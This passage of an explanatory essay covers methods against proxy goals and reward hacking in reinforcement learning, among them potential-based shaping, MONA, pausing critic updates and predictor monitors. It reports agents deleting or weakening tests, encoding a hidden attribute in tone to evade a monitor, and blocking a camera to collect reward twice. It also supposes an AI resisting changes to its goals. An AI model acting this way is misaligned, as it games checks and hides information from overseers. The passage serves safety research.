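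| Move | No bonus | 3 points for each step forward | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Both | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The simple bonus gives the agent a point each time it steps forward and back, so it can score higher by never reaching the goal. Using the potential removes this incentive, because stepping back cancels the bonus for stepping forward.

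In general, the designer chooses a potential Φ (phi) for every situation and adds this bonus at each step:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Consider an attempt that goes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Later bonuses count for less, just as later rewards do, so the total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the bonuses change the total by the same amount for every way of behaving, and whichever was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between situations can change the best behaviour in some environment.

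Suppose the coding agent's potential is the fraction of tests that pass. Breaking a test and then mending it earns no net bonus, which rules out the equivalent of riding in circles. But if the designer forgets to set the potential to 0 at the end, an agent that deletes the failing tests keeps a bonus that it would not get if it failed and left the tests alone.

Designers can change the potential during training as long as each bonus uses the potential that each situation had when the agent reached it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this timing is harder to maintain when a program relearns from stored experience.

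### What shaping does to the learned values

The guarantee covers the best behaviour and leaves the critic's numbers free to change. Adding the bonus to the TD error gives

r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now) + γV(next) − V(now)

which is the ordinary error for a learner whose values are V + Φ. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, used this fact to prove that the bonuses have the same effect as starting the learner with the potential already added to its values. Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates and choose actions in the same way. The proof covers learners that store a separate value for each action in each situation. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the equivalence fails if the potential changes during training.

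So a potential that is high when the message appears amounts to giving the message value before training begins. But after training with shaping, the critic's estimate is the true value minus the potential. When all the tests pass and reward is certain, the true value and the potential are both 1, so the critic's estimate is 0. An engineer who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent did not value passing tests. Yet the agent would make the same choices as without shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that subtracting the potential shifts the value of every action by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the agent compares actions.

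If two goals are equally good in training, shaping cannot make one better than the other. Going to the coin and going to its usual place both earn the full reward while the coin stays put, with or without shaping. The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. Wiewiora warns that if starting values are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a badly chosen potential could make learning much slower.

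The method does fix the fault described earlier, in which an assistant that mistakes value for reward can earn more by staying at an intermediate step than by going on to the goal. A potential adds a bonus only when the agent's situation changes, so without discounting, an agent that stays where it is gets no bonus.

### Stopping value from passing back across steps

A more drastic measure is to give an action no credit for any later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this approach in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, the agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be. Training treats each step as if nothing followed it, which is the same as setting γ to 0. A cue can therefore no longer gain value from a later cue, and any foresight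 has to come from the overseer.

One of their three experiments closely resembles the coding agent. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was rewarded if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Suppose a thorough set of tests and an easy set both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.5 for passing half of the thorough tests or 1.0 for passing all of the easy ones. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with a total of 1.4 and the easy ones with 1.9. MONA credits both with 0.9, so training does not favor the easy tests.

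The results matched this reasoning over ten runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they suspect this affected its learning.

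In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as it could without that information. Designers therefore can't rely on hiding an input if the system controls what reaches its later steps, because it can pass the information on in another form. The monitor may not have caused the secrecy, though, since the model still hid the nationality when the experimenters accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

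The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box going in. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the experimenters made the approval less accurate, an agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but with a suitable intermediate planning distance it still avoided the trick.

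Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made. The trained model learned to influence the copy through its tone and again conveyed nationality covertly. If a reviewer approved the coding agent's edits after seeing whether the tests passed, the message would regain its value in the same way.

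The method also cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. And it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. They thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

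The reward was faulty in all three experiments, so they did not test whether MONA prevents a proxy goal when the reward is correct. Cues that regularly accompany the overseer's approval could still become proxies.

### Pausing the critic

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes training as gradually sculpting a system's desires to match its reward function. With too much sculpting, the system learns to exploit every flaw in that function. If human feedback is part of the reward, the system might kidnap people's families to force good ratings. With too little sculpting, its desires depend on what it happened to learn early, and on vague concepts whose features may stop occurring together in new situations.

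The simplest compromise is to switch off the critic's learning after a fixed time. That works only if the critic learns the intended concept before the flaws. Byrnes doubts that it will. He compares the concepts "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people". Both require a model of what the other person believes, but getting caught has a more direct effect because it annoys the person. A critic may therefore favour the wrong concept from its first update. In the coding example, there is no good time to stop the critic's learning, because the message is worth twice as much as the working program after every trial.

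Byrnes prefers to block only some updates. His *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes a person who sees a large spider and closes their eyes. The brain can innately detect a spider in view but not a hidden one. If its predictor of danger kept learning while the eyes were closed, it would learn that closing them makes spiders harmless. Byrnes proposes that such predictors learn only when there is direct evidence, and that at other times their output stands in for the innate reaction. He thinks people keep caring about absent friends for the same reason. The drawback is that some mistakes never get corrected. For example, someone who panics at the very idea of a spider may stay afraid even after meeting thousands of harmless ones.

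A designer might apply this to the coding agent by letting the critic learn only when an expert has inspected the program. This would keep the agent from learning that undetected cheating leads to reward, but training would still need to include inspected programs that passed the tests despite being faulty.

An AI could also limit its own updates by avoiding experiences that would change its goals, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. This strategy would protect bad goals as well as good ones.

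### Setting a value by hand

If training attaches value to the wrong concept, an engineer might instead attach value directly to the intended one. Byrnes set out this idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). He asks readers to imagine becoming devoted to the moon after the person they most admire calls it wonderful. They might collect moon-themed cards, apply to become astronauts and oppose anyone who wanted to blow up the moon. Valuing one concept would change how they judge many different plans.

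As in Herd's proposal, engineers would find the activity inside the AI that represents human flourishing, perhaps by showing it videos in which people use the phrase "human flourishing", and give that activity a very high value in the critic. They could let all other values fade. Useful habits, such as recharging a battery, would regain value because they lead to flourishing.

Byrnes listed many ways this could fail. The activity might represent "a person saying the words" instead of flourishing. Engineers would have to act after the AI understood the concept but before it could resist them. The useful habits might become ends in themselves, though he expected them to remain less valuable than the concept that gave them value. That expectation depends on keeping the original value high, because in the earlier calculation with the light and the tone, the borrowed value overtook the original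 once the original began to fall. In his 2025 essay, he describes a version that would keep the chosen desire from fading and prevent any other desire from becoming comparably strong.

By then he had become more pessimistic. His main worry was that a concept is a bundle of associations, which shift as the AI learns. A person who wonders whether some strange future counts as flourishing keeps consulting their own feelings about it. The AI would have the concept without those feelings, so it might extend the concept in ways that people would find plainly wrong.

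A commenter replied that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions acquired in training, and that much of human morality comes from culture, not instinct. Byrnes had argued in a footnote that strange scenarios are less unfamiliar to language models than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. So they disagree about how well learned moral intuitions will guide models in situations unlike anything in human writing.

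### Checking the result

A single critic gives one number, which does not show what it is based on. Byrnes suggests training a separate value predictor for each source of reward, and perhaps others that only monitor the system. The coding agent could have one predictor for the visible tests, one for a hidden set of tests and one for the reviewer's verdict. If a proposed edit raised the first prediction and lowered the other two, the engineers would have a reason to inspect it even if they did not understand it.

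These predictors predict only what someone chose in advance, and they can all fail in the same way. If the visible and hidden tests always agreed in training, all three predictors might rely on the message and give no warning when the agent deleted a test.

Experiments that separate a cue from its goal are more direct. Researchers have moved the coin, offered maze agents a choice between two objects, and changed the nationality on a loan application while keeping everything else the same. Changing the nationality greatly reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained model but did not affect the MONA model, which showed that only the first was using nationality. For the coding agent, a tester could show the critic a faulty program with the message and a working program without it. The tester should also give the agent a task in which deleting a test is easier than fixing the program, because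 an actor can have habits that its critic does not reflect.

A devaluation test, like the ones that spoiled an animal's food, would check whether the agent still pursues the message after it has lost its purpose. The tester could tell the agent that the visible tests are obsolete and no longer count, without showing it the message, and then give it a new task with no reward. An agent that still ran the tests might only be looking for useful information about the program. The evidence would be stronger if the agent did extra work to make the message appear, knowing that it carried no information.

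The table shows how far researchers have taken each measure in artificial systems.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Teach the intended feature first | Maze experiments found an effect of order; its use as a safeguard is a proposal |
| Break the correlation | Tried, and corrected the agents' goals in several games |
| Limit the critic's inputs | Proposal, with evidence from animals |
| Full returns | Tried for accuracy and stability, not to correct proxy goals |
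| Potential-based shaping | Proved to preserve the best behaviour, but not to produce the intended values |
| MONA | Tried in three small settings with faulty rewards |
| Pause updates selectively | Proposal |
| Set a concept's value by hand | Proposal, which Byrnes now doubts |
| Separate value predictors as monitors | Proposal |
| Separate the cue from the goal | Tried in games, mazes and the loan experiment |
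| Devalue the reward | Planned for language-model agents, with no results found |
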